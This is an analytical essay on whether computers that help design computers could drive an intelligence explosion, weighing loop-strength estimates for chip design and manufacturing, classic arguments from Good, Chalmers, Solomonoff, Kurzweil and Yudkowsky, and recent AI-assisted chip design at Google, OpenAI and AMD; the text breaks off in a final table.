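GPUs have sped up some of the computing in chip development. They suit the calculations for masks, the stencils used to print chips, because these calculations repeat similar steps over a huge area. In tests with TSMC, NVIDIA's software ran 45 times as fast as the CPU version on masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast on conventional ones. Generative AI later doubled the speed by proposing a nearly correct mask, which NVIDIA then refines with conventional physics software. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a 45-fold gain takes about eight years.

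According to Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design*, tape-out, which includes the mask calculations, took 25 days for Intel's first 65 nm processor. It took 10 days for the first 45 nm one, after Intel had built a larger and better organised computing system. To show the time saved on a whole chip, the table puts these durations into an 18-month project. Some companies used to produce chips at that pace, according to Matt Graham of Cadence. The last row assumes that all of tape-out becomes 45 times as fast.

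| Tape-out | Whole project | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 days | 548 days | 1.00 |
| 10 days | 533 days | 1.03 |
| 5 hours | 523 days | 1.05 |

Fifteen days can still be worth enough to justify buying more computers. Intel did so when a step at the end of the schedule was delaying its products, and it valued the new system at $44.72 million. But the feedback loop is weak because tape-out was already less than 5% of the project. Tape-out also requires more and more computing. Intel's computing capacity for it rose 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024, and much of the increase went into calculating more complicated masks.

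The same arithmetic applies to developing a manufacturing process. Suppose a trial needs 10 days of mask calculations and then 90 days in the factory. Doubling the speed of the calculations shortens the trial to 95 days, which is 5% faster. Making them 45 times as fast shortens it to just over 90 days, which is 11% faster, and any further speedup would save almost nothing. Many trials reuse existing masks and would gain even less.

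Simulation could help more by making some trials unnecessary. If it let engineers skip one trial in five, a series of trials would finish 1.25 times as fast, however long each one took. TSMC is adopting GPU-accelerated simulations of manufacturing steps and transistors, and NVIDIA quotes a TSMC director who expects them to "expedite process development". Neither company has published the number of trials avoided, which would be far more informative than the speed of the software.

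Computers can also help people understand trials they have already run. Harris described an Intel engineer who wrote software to watch a working chip through an electron microscope by tracking how the chip's electric charges disturbed the beam. This revealed the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. In such cases, Harris said, the limit is often how quickly people can try out new tools.

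### The rest of the economy

Tim Tyler, whose view Yudkowsky had set out to refute, accepted that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel, but he thought this was the wrong thing to test. The chips also help people elsewhere who write design software, build other computer parts and put useful information online, and Intel's engineers then use what those people produce.

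Much of the help comes from outside Intel. Intel was spending four times as much on design software as on servers, and by 2013 it bought much of that software from other companies. SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026) counts 72,544 employees at companies that sell design tools, ready-made blocks and related services. Suppliers of factory equipment use computers too. If everyone, not just Intel, had been stuck with 1998 computers, chips would surely have improved more slowly.

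So Yudkowsky's test probably understates the total effect of computers. But Tyler made the stronger claim that people would not see steady technological progress unless they were part of a self-improving system. That doesn't follow, since a growing number of researchers can also produce steady progress. The wider loop also operated throughout the history of Moore's law. The two-year doubling time already includes any help it gave, so the loop is no reason to expect a faster one.

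### Separate estimates for design and manufacturing

For design, Intel's spending suggests a loop strength of about 1.03 to 1.06 per doubling of computing power. If engineers spend 10% to 30% of a project waiting for computers, Amdahl's law gives 1.05 to 1.18. Nobody has published a good measurement of that waiting time, but a loop strength of about 1.1 seems reasonable, which is well above Yudkowsky's 1.01 and far below the 2 implied by Harris's estimate.

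For manufacturing, 1.01 to 1.05 is more likely, because most of the time is spent building factories, processing wafers and measuring the results. The number could be higher if simulation replaces many physical trials. It also matters more for Moore's law than the number for design, since a better design tool can't put more transistors on a chip than the factory can print.

Even a small effect can compound over many doublings of computer power. Making computers a million times as powerful takes about 20 doublings. At a loop strength of 1.02, that would raise the pace of manufacturing development by a factor of 1.5. At 1.1, it would raise the pace of design by a factor of 6.7, if the loop did not weaken along the way. Under Amdahl's law, the loop would weaken unless software kept taking over more of the engineers' work.

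## Which arguments for an intelligence explosion start from computers designing computers?

A loop strength of 1.02 or 1.1 applies to engineers who use computers as tools. People who predict an intelligence explosion are mostly thinking of computers that do the engineers' job themselves. Some argue from the nature of design work, and others from the history of computing.

### Design as an intellectual task

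Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote that an "explosion" would follow once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. The famous version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
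3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

This argument doesn't depend on any record of computers helping to design computers, and it doesn't apply to existing design software. A placement program arranges gates better than any engineer, but it can't decide what the chip should do.

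The weak point is the move from better machines to an explosion, because a machine that designs better than people do can't necessarily design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) connects the two in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine designs better than people do, it can design something better than anything people can design, including the first machine. That gives a second machine, but a long series requires the further assumption that each machine is a sufficiently better designer than the one before.

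A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks showed how much depends on that assumption. Suppose people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people would accept this conclusion. Chalmers recounts the argument in a 2012 reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*. He points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain's capacity may limit the gains.

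### Extendible methods and proportional gains

Chalmers's own argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence, barring a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step.

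Chalmers's argument for intelligence beyond the human level relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain into software, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter one. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

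The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to pass the human level, and that the argument does not rely on extendibility after that. The step to superintelligence depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

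Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, on some sensible scale. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, even though every machine still designs a better one.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is thin evidence because it compares two people at one moment, while the thesis concerns a long series of machines, each facing problems its predecessors could not solve. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. None of the 26 commentaries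 on the 2010 paper focused on the thesis.

### What a compiler can and cannot show

Compilers are extendible, since programmers have kept improving them for decades, but they fail the proportionality test. Six years of work on Clang made the compiler's own code only about 1.8% faster, and this speedup hardly helped anyone write the next version.

Yudkowsky compared a self-optimising compiler to buying a single bond and spending the interest. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he argued that a process fed by its own output can stall indefinitely if that output stops rising, and that this is why self-optimising compilers don't take off.

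The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue against an intelligence explosion in his 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's target as the idea of programs that design better and better versions of themselves without end. A compiler that compiles itself improves once, and further rounds only produce copies.

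Chiang is right about compilers, because the source stays the same from one round to the next. But the machine that Good described would write new source. If s is the source of a program and d(s) is the source that the program writes for its successor, the series is

s, d(s), d(d(s)), …

Compilers don't show whether this series settles down or keeps improving. They are a good counterexample to the claim that any program able to work on itself will improve at a runaway pace, but they aren't evidence about programs that do research.

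### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the idea into a model with dates. The model starts with a machine that solves problems about as well as a computer scientist. Solomonoff assumed that people would buy more such machines every year, and that computing would get cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial.

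Let c be the size of the research community, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the annual spending on artificial researchers. (At R = 1 and starting prices, a year's spending buys as many machines as there are human researchers.) Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

With c fixed at 1, Solomonoff wanted x to double every four years, the rate he took as normal. This makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

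dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Since c² soon dominates the right-hand side, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. The time is about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21 years if R is 0.01. (Solomonoff's own figures are about a tenth of a year longer.)

Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain might have cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of normal progress would cut the price of all 10,000 to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to an R of 0.1. In the model, the research community then doubles after 5.3 years, again after a further 2.8, and again after another 1.4. It reaches 100 times its original size after 10.9 years and becomes infinite about six weeks later.

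Solomonoff thought a growth factor of 100 was very likely, but he didn't expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. The only basis for expecting undiscovered technologies to continue that trend was "a faith based on performance of the past".

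The equation for x conflicts with the history of chips. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at about the same rate. If the rate of progress were proportional to the number of researchers, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast by 2014.

That error matters less than one might expect. Suppose each doubling of x makes further progress 13% slower for the same number of researchers, which matches the baseline estimate for chips (a β of 0.2). With R at 0.1, the model then reaches infinity after about 14.6 years instead of 11. Only a β of 1 or more would prevent this. The explosion comes mainly from the assumption that people can buy researchers at a price that falls as the research succeeds, which has never been possible with human engineers.

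### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues directly from the record of tools that help to build better tools:

1. Each stage of a technology provides more powerful tools for developing the next, so progress is exponential.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into developing it, so the exponential rate itself rises.
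3. When one approach reaches its limits, as shrinking transistors eventually must, another takes over.
4. So progress will keep accelerating, until to people today it would appear to explode.

Kurzweil uses computer-aided design as an example of the first premise and as part of his answer to critics. A population of rabbits stops growing when it runs out of food and space, but in Kurzweil's view a technology supplies its own main resource, better tools. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he adds that engineers designed the first computers on paper, while computers now work out many details of their successors. He expects the process to keep accelerating when technology takes full control of its own development.

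Kurzweil's mathematical model supports less than this. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

Together, these equations give dV/dt = c₁c₂·V, which is exponential growth (the growth equation with p = 1). Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law". So even if computers did all the work of accumulating knowledge, as the second equation implies, the design loop would not increase the percentage growth rate in this model.

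To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially for reasons outside the model:

dW/dt = c₂·N·V

Now the growth rate is proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too. (Kurzweil's printed solution simplifies to an exponential of t², which accelerates more slowly than his equations imply.) All the acceleration comes from people spending more money every year. If they stopped increasing their spending, growth would go back to a constant rate.

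Kurzweil calls the link between V (computing power) and W (knowledge of how to build computers) conservative, because innovations often multiply computing power instead of adding to it. A stronger link would bring acceleration without extra spending. But in the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000. It would have reached 0.9 years by 2026, whereas the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

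### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel suggested that the existing loop was weak. *Sustained Strong Recursion* contrasts that loop with an imaginary case in which the engineers are uploads, people whose minds run as software on the chips they design. Yudkowsky writes that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers."

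Chips might improve exponentially with calendar time, or with the time that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. The history of Moore's law fits both hypotheses equally well because human brains work at a constant speed. The hypotheses lead to different predictions only if researchers speed up. Yudkowsky thought the second hypothesis was more plausible.

Let y be the subjective time that researchers have experienced, and s the speed of their computers. If chips improve exponentially with subjective time, then in suitable units

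s = e^y

Researchers who run on these computers experience time at rate s, so

dy/dt = e^y

To solve this, multiply both sides by e^(−y) and integrate, which gives −e^(−y) = t − C for some constant C, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and y goes to plus infinity. The speed s satisfies ds/dt = s², which is the growth equation with p = 2.

The table shows the same process in steps. It starts from Yudkowsky's doubling time of 18 months, and researchers move to faster chips only when a doubling is complete.

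| Speed reached | Subjective months for this doubling | Calendar months for this doubling | Calendar months in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 18 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 16 | 18 | 2.25 | 33.75 |

The total approaches 36 months. The continuous equation gives faster growth because researchers benefit from each improvement as soon as they make it. Speed first doubles after 13 months and becomes infinite after 26.

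Yudkowsky applied the same test as with the bonds. If these researchers had chips from six doublings ahead, but not the knowledge of how to make them, they would make progress 64 times as fast. The loop strength is therefore 2 per doubling, compared with roughly 1.1 for chip design and 1.02 for manufacturing today.

Even a long technical obstacle would cause only a short delay in calendar time. Suppose the scenario began in 2008, and chips stopped improving for ten subjective years once they reached the speed people would normally have achieved by 2020. Chip speed would already have doubled eight times, a factor of 256, so the ten years would last about two weeks in calendar time.

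Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and listed the assumptions behind it:

- Everyone else runs on the same chips too, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories.
- Robots and sensors speed up as fast as the researchers do.
- Moore's law has not yet reached physical limits.
- Uploads gain speed even when chips improve by doing more things in parallel.
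- Nobody makes extra copies of researchers as computing gets cheaper, or pays for researchers to run faster than others.
- Nobody makes the uploads more intelligent, though someone surely would try.

The last two make the scenario too slow. The assumption about robots does the most to make it too fast, because factories take up so much of the time. If nine of the 18 months are physical work that never speeds up, successive doublings take 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months, and the time approaches nine months. Progress never becomes more than twice as fast as at the start, so no explosion follows, however quickly the researchers think. Yudkowsky noted that if sensors and manipulators were the limiting resource, their rate of improvement should replace that of computers in the equation.

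Hanson objected in the comments to the use of the word "recursive". He argued that if it means accelerating growth, nobody has shown that speeding up researchers would produce it. If it means a loop of factors that reinforce each other, nobody has shown that such loops accelerate, and some don't. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

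In a simple loop of the kind Hanson had in mind, the quality of chips rises at a rate equal to the square root of the quality of design software, and vice versa. Improvements in each would keep speeding up the other forever. But if the two start out equal, both follow the growth equation with p = 0.5, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

Yudkowsky replied that he used "recursion" in a different sense, to mean taking a process that produces y = F(t) and feeding its output back into its speed, which gives dy/dt = F(y). The result depends on F. If F is exponential, y explodes, but if F is logarithmic, dy/dt = log y and y grows only slightly faster than a straight line. On this reading, the two agreed about the mathematics, and Hanson's point counts against inferring acceleration from the mere existence of a loop. That point leaves open which F describes research by machines.

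### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) took up that question without imagining uploaded minds. An AI can invest intellectual work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms for thinking, which then let it do more intellectual work. The issue is how large the return is and whether the AI can keep reinvesting it.

Yudkowsky borrows notation from nuclear physics but warns that he does not intend an argument by analogy. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 counting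 only the neutrons released immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

| Return | Outcome | Main argument for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k below 1 | "Fizzle" | Many tasks need exponentially more computing for each further gain |
| k slightly above 1 | "Combustion" | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it grows at a roughly exponential rate |
| Prompt k well above 1 | "Explosion" | Evolution didn't need ever longer periods to produce large gains in intelligence |

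The middle case is Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson's position. In Hanson's model of an economy that runs on uploads, output doubles anywhere from once every month to once every year, which would be a huge change but leave people some time to react.

The two loops in computing also differ in whether their returns are prompt or delayed. Better chips arrive years after the work that leads to them, because someone has to build factories. An AI that rewrote its own software, or bought time on existing machines, could use the gains almost immediately. A compiler that compiles itself also benefits promptly, but compiling the same source again brings no further gain.

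As evidence for an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is also indirect, because natural selection works very differently from engineering, and the difficulty of one may not match the difficulty of the other. The history of chips is more directly relevant, and chips did become harder to improve.

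### The argument from computational complexity

The argument for a fizzle assumes that w units of intellectual work on self-improvement return only log(w) units. With natural logarithms, an investment of 1,000 units returns about 6.908 units. Adding that return to the investment raises the next return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues for a similar view. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold under Moore's law, and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, yet the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence produce only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. The post models this by making the growth rate of intelligence proportional to the logarithm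 of intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, and each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the one before. This growth rate corresponds to the logarithmic F in Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson.

The post disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. It succeeds, because a consistent model in which self-improvement fizzles is enough to make the explosion questionable, but the model may still be wrong. The chess evidence depends on the logarithmic rating scale, as Ord's discussion of chess programs showed. The post treats machine design as a question in complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. It calls diminishing returns "very plausible" but doesn't prove that machine design has them.

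In October 2026 AI disproved a well-known conjecture that supported this kind of pessimism. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any of the 2^n ways to assign true or false to n variables makes a logical formula true, where the formula is built from clauses of three terms each. The conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that every method for solving 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. This would mean that each doubling of computing power extends the largest solvable problem by only a fixed number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, described in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic (October 2026) posted another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

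P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means that the time grows only as a power of the problem's size. To show why the difference matters, the table gives, for three possible running times, the largest problem a computer could solve in about a billion steps and in a billion times as many.

| Running time | 2^30 steps | 2^60 steps | Increase |
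| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^n (exponential) | 30 | 60 | 2-fold |
| 2^√n (one example of subexponential) | 900 | 3,600 | 4-fold |
| n³ (a power of n) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024-fold |

The refutation rules out exponential time for 3-SAT, so the strict version of the fizzle argument no longer applies to that problem. But returns can still diminish severely. In the middle row, a billion times as much computing makes the largest solvable problem only four times as big. Returns like those in the last row would require a method whose running time grows as a power of n, and finding one for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP.

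The Princeton post doesn't mention the hypothesis, and its argument from chess is unaffected. It is also unclear how much worst-case results of either kind matter for designing machines, and commenters on Yudkowsky's *New report*, a summary of the 2013 paper, disagreed about it. One expected an explosion to be faster if computers could quickly solve the problems these results cover. Others replied that many of these problems are easy except in a few cases that rarely come up, and that evolution produced working designs by finding good solutions rather than the best ones. Chip designers also accept good solutions when they use simulated annealing for placement, which is NP-complete.

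## What changes when AI models design the chips?

Good's argument depends on a machine that can design machines itself, and AI models now do some chip design. They have arranged blocks on Google's processors and rewritten arithmetic circuits for OpenAI and AMD. Design has become faster and some circuits smaller, but a factory still has to manufacture each finished design.

### Learned placement

The first well-known attempt was at placement. A large chip contains millions of gates as well as macros, which are big ready-made blocks, mostly memories. Engineers used to place macros largely by hand, which took weeks or months because moving one affects where everything else fits.

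In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) at Google trained a neural network to do it:

1. The network receives a list of the parts and the connections between them.
2. It puts one macro on a grid, then the next, until all of them have a place.
3. A conventional program places the gates, grouped into clusters.
4. Another program scores the layout by estimated wire length, crowding of wires and density of parts.
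5. Training adjusts the network so that choices that led to good scores become more likely.

Simulated annealing starts from scratch on every chip, whereas this network can use what it learned from earlier ones. Its gains could therefore compound, with each finished chip making the next easier to lay out. After training on blocks from Google's earlier AI processors (TPUs), the network laid out new blocks in under six hours. Google reported that these layouts matched or beat its engineers' own. It used the method on its next TPU and later named it AlphaChip.

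Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce this in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Google had published much of its code but not its chip designs, so they rebuilt the missing code and used public designs. Annealing usually got better scores than the network, and a commercial program from Cadence usually produced better final layouts. The scores also poorly predicted the quality of the finished layout. Kahng had welcomed the Google paper in a *Nature* commentary when it came out, but he retracted the commentary in 2023.

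Igor Markov, a placement researcher at Synopsys, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), arguing that the original paper left out results and data that readers needed to check it, and that the method was slower and worse than existing ones.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the network, which removed its main advantage. They said Cheng's team had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training too early. They also pointed out that Markov's employer sells competing software.

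Both sides may be right about their own experiments. Cheng and colleagues tested what an outsider could get from the published method, while Google's results depended on practice with private designs. Nobody seriously disputes that Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts. It is still unclear whether the method beats a well-tuned annealer or the best commercial software on the same modern chip with the same computing time. Google reports that over three TPU generations, AlphaChip's use grew from 10 blocks to 25, and its reduction in wire length compared with the engineers' layouts grew from 3.2% to 6.2%. This is consistent with experience helping, but Google's engineers were also improving the method.

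NVIDIA has trained systems for narrower jobs. One, NVCell, lays out the small standard circuits that make up chips. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and NVCell does it overnight on one GPU. Another system designed an adder that takes up 25% less area than one from standard tools. NVCell saves a lot of work, but NVIDIA's main GPU designs still came out two years apart, in 2022, 2024 and 2026, so the cell layouts were probably not what held up the schedule.

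### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system from Google DeepMind. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The system works on any problem where a computer can score the answer.

AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. The TPU's designers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip. The synthesis software used later in the process had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve's change gained less than it would have otherwise.

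AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's training. It found better ways to split up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a short program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. This made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel therefore took up about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve needed days for the kind of tuning that had taken engineers months.

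This means Gemini helped to train Gemini. A 1% gain is too small to bring the next improvement noticeably sooner, but Google could use it without manufacturing anything.

### The circuits in Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running a trained model instead of training one. From early 2025 its engineers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to look for better arithmetic circuits, according to 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a Chinese account of the work. (Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), names the model as GPT-4o.)

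Synthesis software simplifies the logic between storage cells but mostly keeps the cells where the RTL code puts them. A model that rewrites the code can move the cells.

Suppose a circuit multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products, which takes 15 additions. If the circuit does the additions in a chain, each one waits for the one before, so a signal passes through 15 adders. If it adds neighbouring products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, a signal passes through only four adders.

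The designer also has to decide where to store the intermediate results between clock ticks. The 16 products take up 256 bits. After two layers of addition, four 18-bit sums remain, which take up 72 bits. Storing the sums instead of the products saves 184 storage cells, but the signals have to pass through two more adders before the clock ticks.

One redesigned multiplier in Jalapeño took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15%, with no change in delay. OpenAI estimated that the models' changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by about 10% in the matrix unit. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), reports that OpenAI had earlier given the vector unit's reduction as 8%. The changes worked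 in the first finished chips.

Those percentages apply to two units, not to the whole chip. OpenAI has not said how much of the chip these units occupy. If the vector unit took up 10% and the matrix unit 30%, the whole chip would be about 4% smaller.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. The two figures are compatible because the company starts counting later. Tape-out was in November 2025, so OpenAI's nine months would have started around February 2025.

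How OpenAI's chip compares with others depends on which figure we use. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives the usual development time as 18 to 24 months or longer. Against 18 months, a nine-month design is twice as fast, which fits the headline claim in Roach's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) that OpenAI halved typical timelines. But if the usual 18 months include planning and assembling a team, OpenAI was only 1.13 times as fast.

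Besides its models, OpenAI credits Broadcom, an experienced chip company that turned the design into silicon, and close collaboration between its own hardware and software teams. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic choices and had a very strong team.

Chips can also be developed quickly without AI. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi et al., 2017) reports that Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in its data centres in 15 months, though that chip was much simpler than Jalapeño. If OpenAI begins deploying Jalapeño at the end of 2026 as planned, the chip will have taken about 22 months from the start of design. The models probably shortened that schedule, but nobody has published enough to show by how much.

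### How much of the performance comes from AI?

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. The table gives peak throughput in tokens (pieces of text) per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power.

| Model | Jalapeño | NVIDIA | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
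| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 |

Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab but call the comparison "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Jalapeño's real competitor, they say, is the newer Rubin, which uses the same new type of memory. They estimate that Jalapeño still produces more text per megawatt than the best published Rubin results, and that the two are about equal on cost. They also note that the tests used short, simple exchanges, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of AI agents.

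The smaller circuits can explain only part of this lead. Even if the whole chip had shrunk by 13%, and OpenAI had filled the freed space with more circuits that used no extra power, throughput would have risen by about 15%. The rest has to come from the chip's overall architecture, its memory and its software.

AI also helped write the software. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Claude's C compiler did far worse against GCC. Within two months, the team also got three models outside its plan running well with AI's help. On existing chips, Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks.

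### AMD's processors

Jalapeño was a new design, so one might expect it to have had a lot of room for improvement. AMD's flagship GPU is a harder test because AMD's engineers had been refining it for years. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes applying the same approach to that GPU. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks, and Synopsys software checked whether each new version still behaved correctly and estimated its power, performance and area.

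The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, also reports the claim that the work completed a year of development in less than five months. The gains were below 10% on blocks for AMD's next flagship CPU.

The 14% and the five months describe the same work, so we shouldn't multiply them. If a year's work would normally bring 14%, getting it in five months means working 2.4 times as fast. As with Jalapeño, the gain applies only to the rewritten blocks. 雷峰网 points out that OpenAI has not said how the 14% divides between power, performance and area.

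The rewritten code is hard to check because its timing can change as well as its results. If a multiplier delivers its answer after one cycle but the circuits around it still collect the answer after two, the chip may fail even though the arithmetic is right. Removing a storage cell that looks unnecessary can also cause an error, because the cell may be needed to hold a result while the next circuit is busy. That error appears only when new data arrive at that moment.

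Siemens' surveys found that checking takes about half of a chip project's time, which limits the gains from rewriting designs faster. OpenAI and Synopsys are therefore building GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate the design software itself (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). It should be able to read a report of a failed check or a late signal and try a new version. This could save engineers a lot of time, though each attempt still has to wait for the software to run.

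### Do better models design better circuits?

AI can strengthen the loop only if better models are better at design. OpenAI tested this on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors that use the free RISC-V instruction set. In one task, a model had to make the existing code faster. In the other, it had to design the processor from only a written specification. A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, the score combined the number of instructions completed per clock cycle with an estimate of the clock speed.

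Across 9,881 scored runs, the newest of the five models, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest on average at improving both processors, with about 112,000 tokens per run. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. All five models scored higher when they designed from a specification than when they edited existing code.

The models' ranking is more informative than the size of their gains. PicoRV32's designer made it small rather than fast, and it typically needs about four clock cycles per instruction. An engineer given 16 times the area could easily speed it up with textbook methods. A model working from a specification could also leave out features such as performance counters. The test also did not check timing after the wires were in place.

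### What exists in silicon

Startups have made bolder claims with less physical evidence. Architect Labs has its Redwood design running on a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This can show that the logic works, but it is a poor guide to how fast a custom chip would run or how much power it would use.

Frostbite is a new processor architecture that AI agents designed from scratch, according to the startup behind it. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in tests before manufacture, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in sequence. On the 15 programs that AI had not tuned for it, the figure was 3.83. Power estimates for an unbuilt chip can be very inaccurate, and tuning software for one processor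 gives it an advantage that doesn't come from the hardware.

| Design | AI's contribution | State of the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google TPUs | Placement of blocks | In use in data centres |
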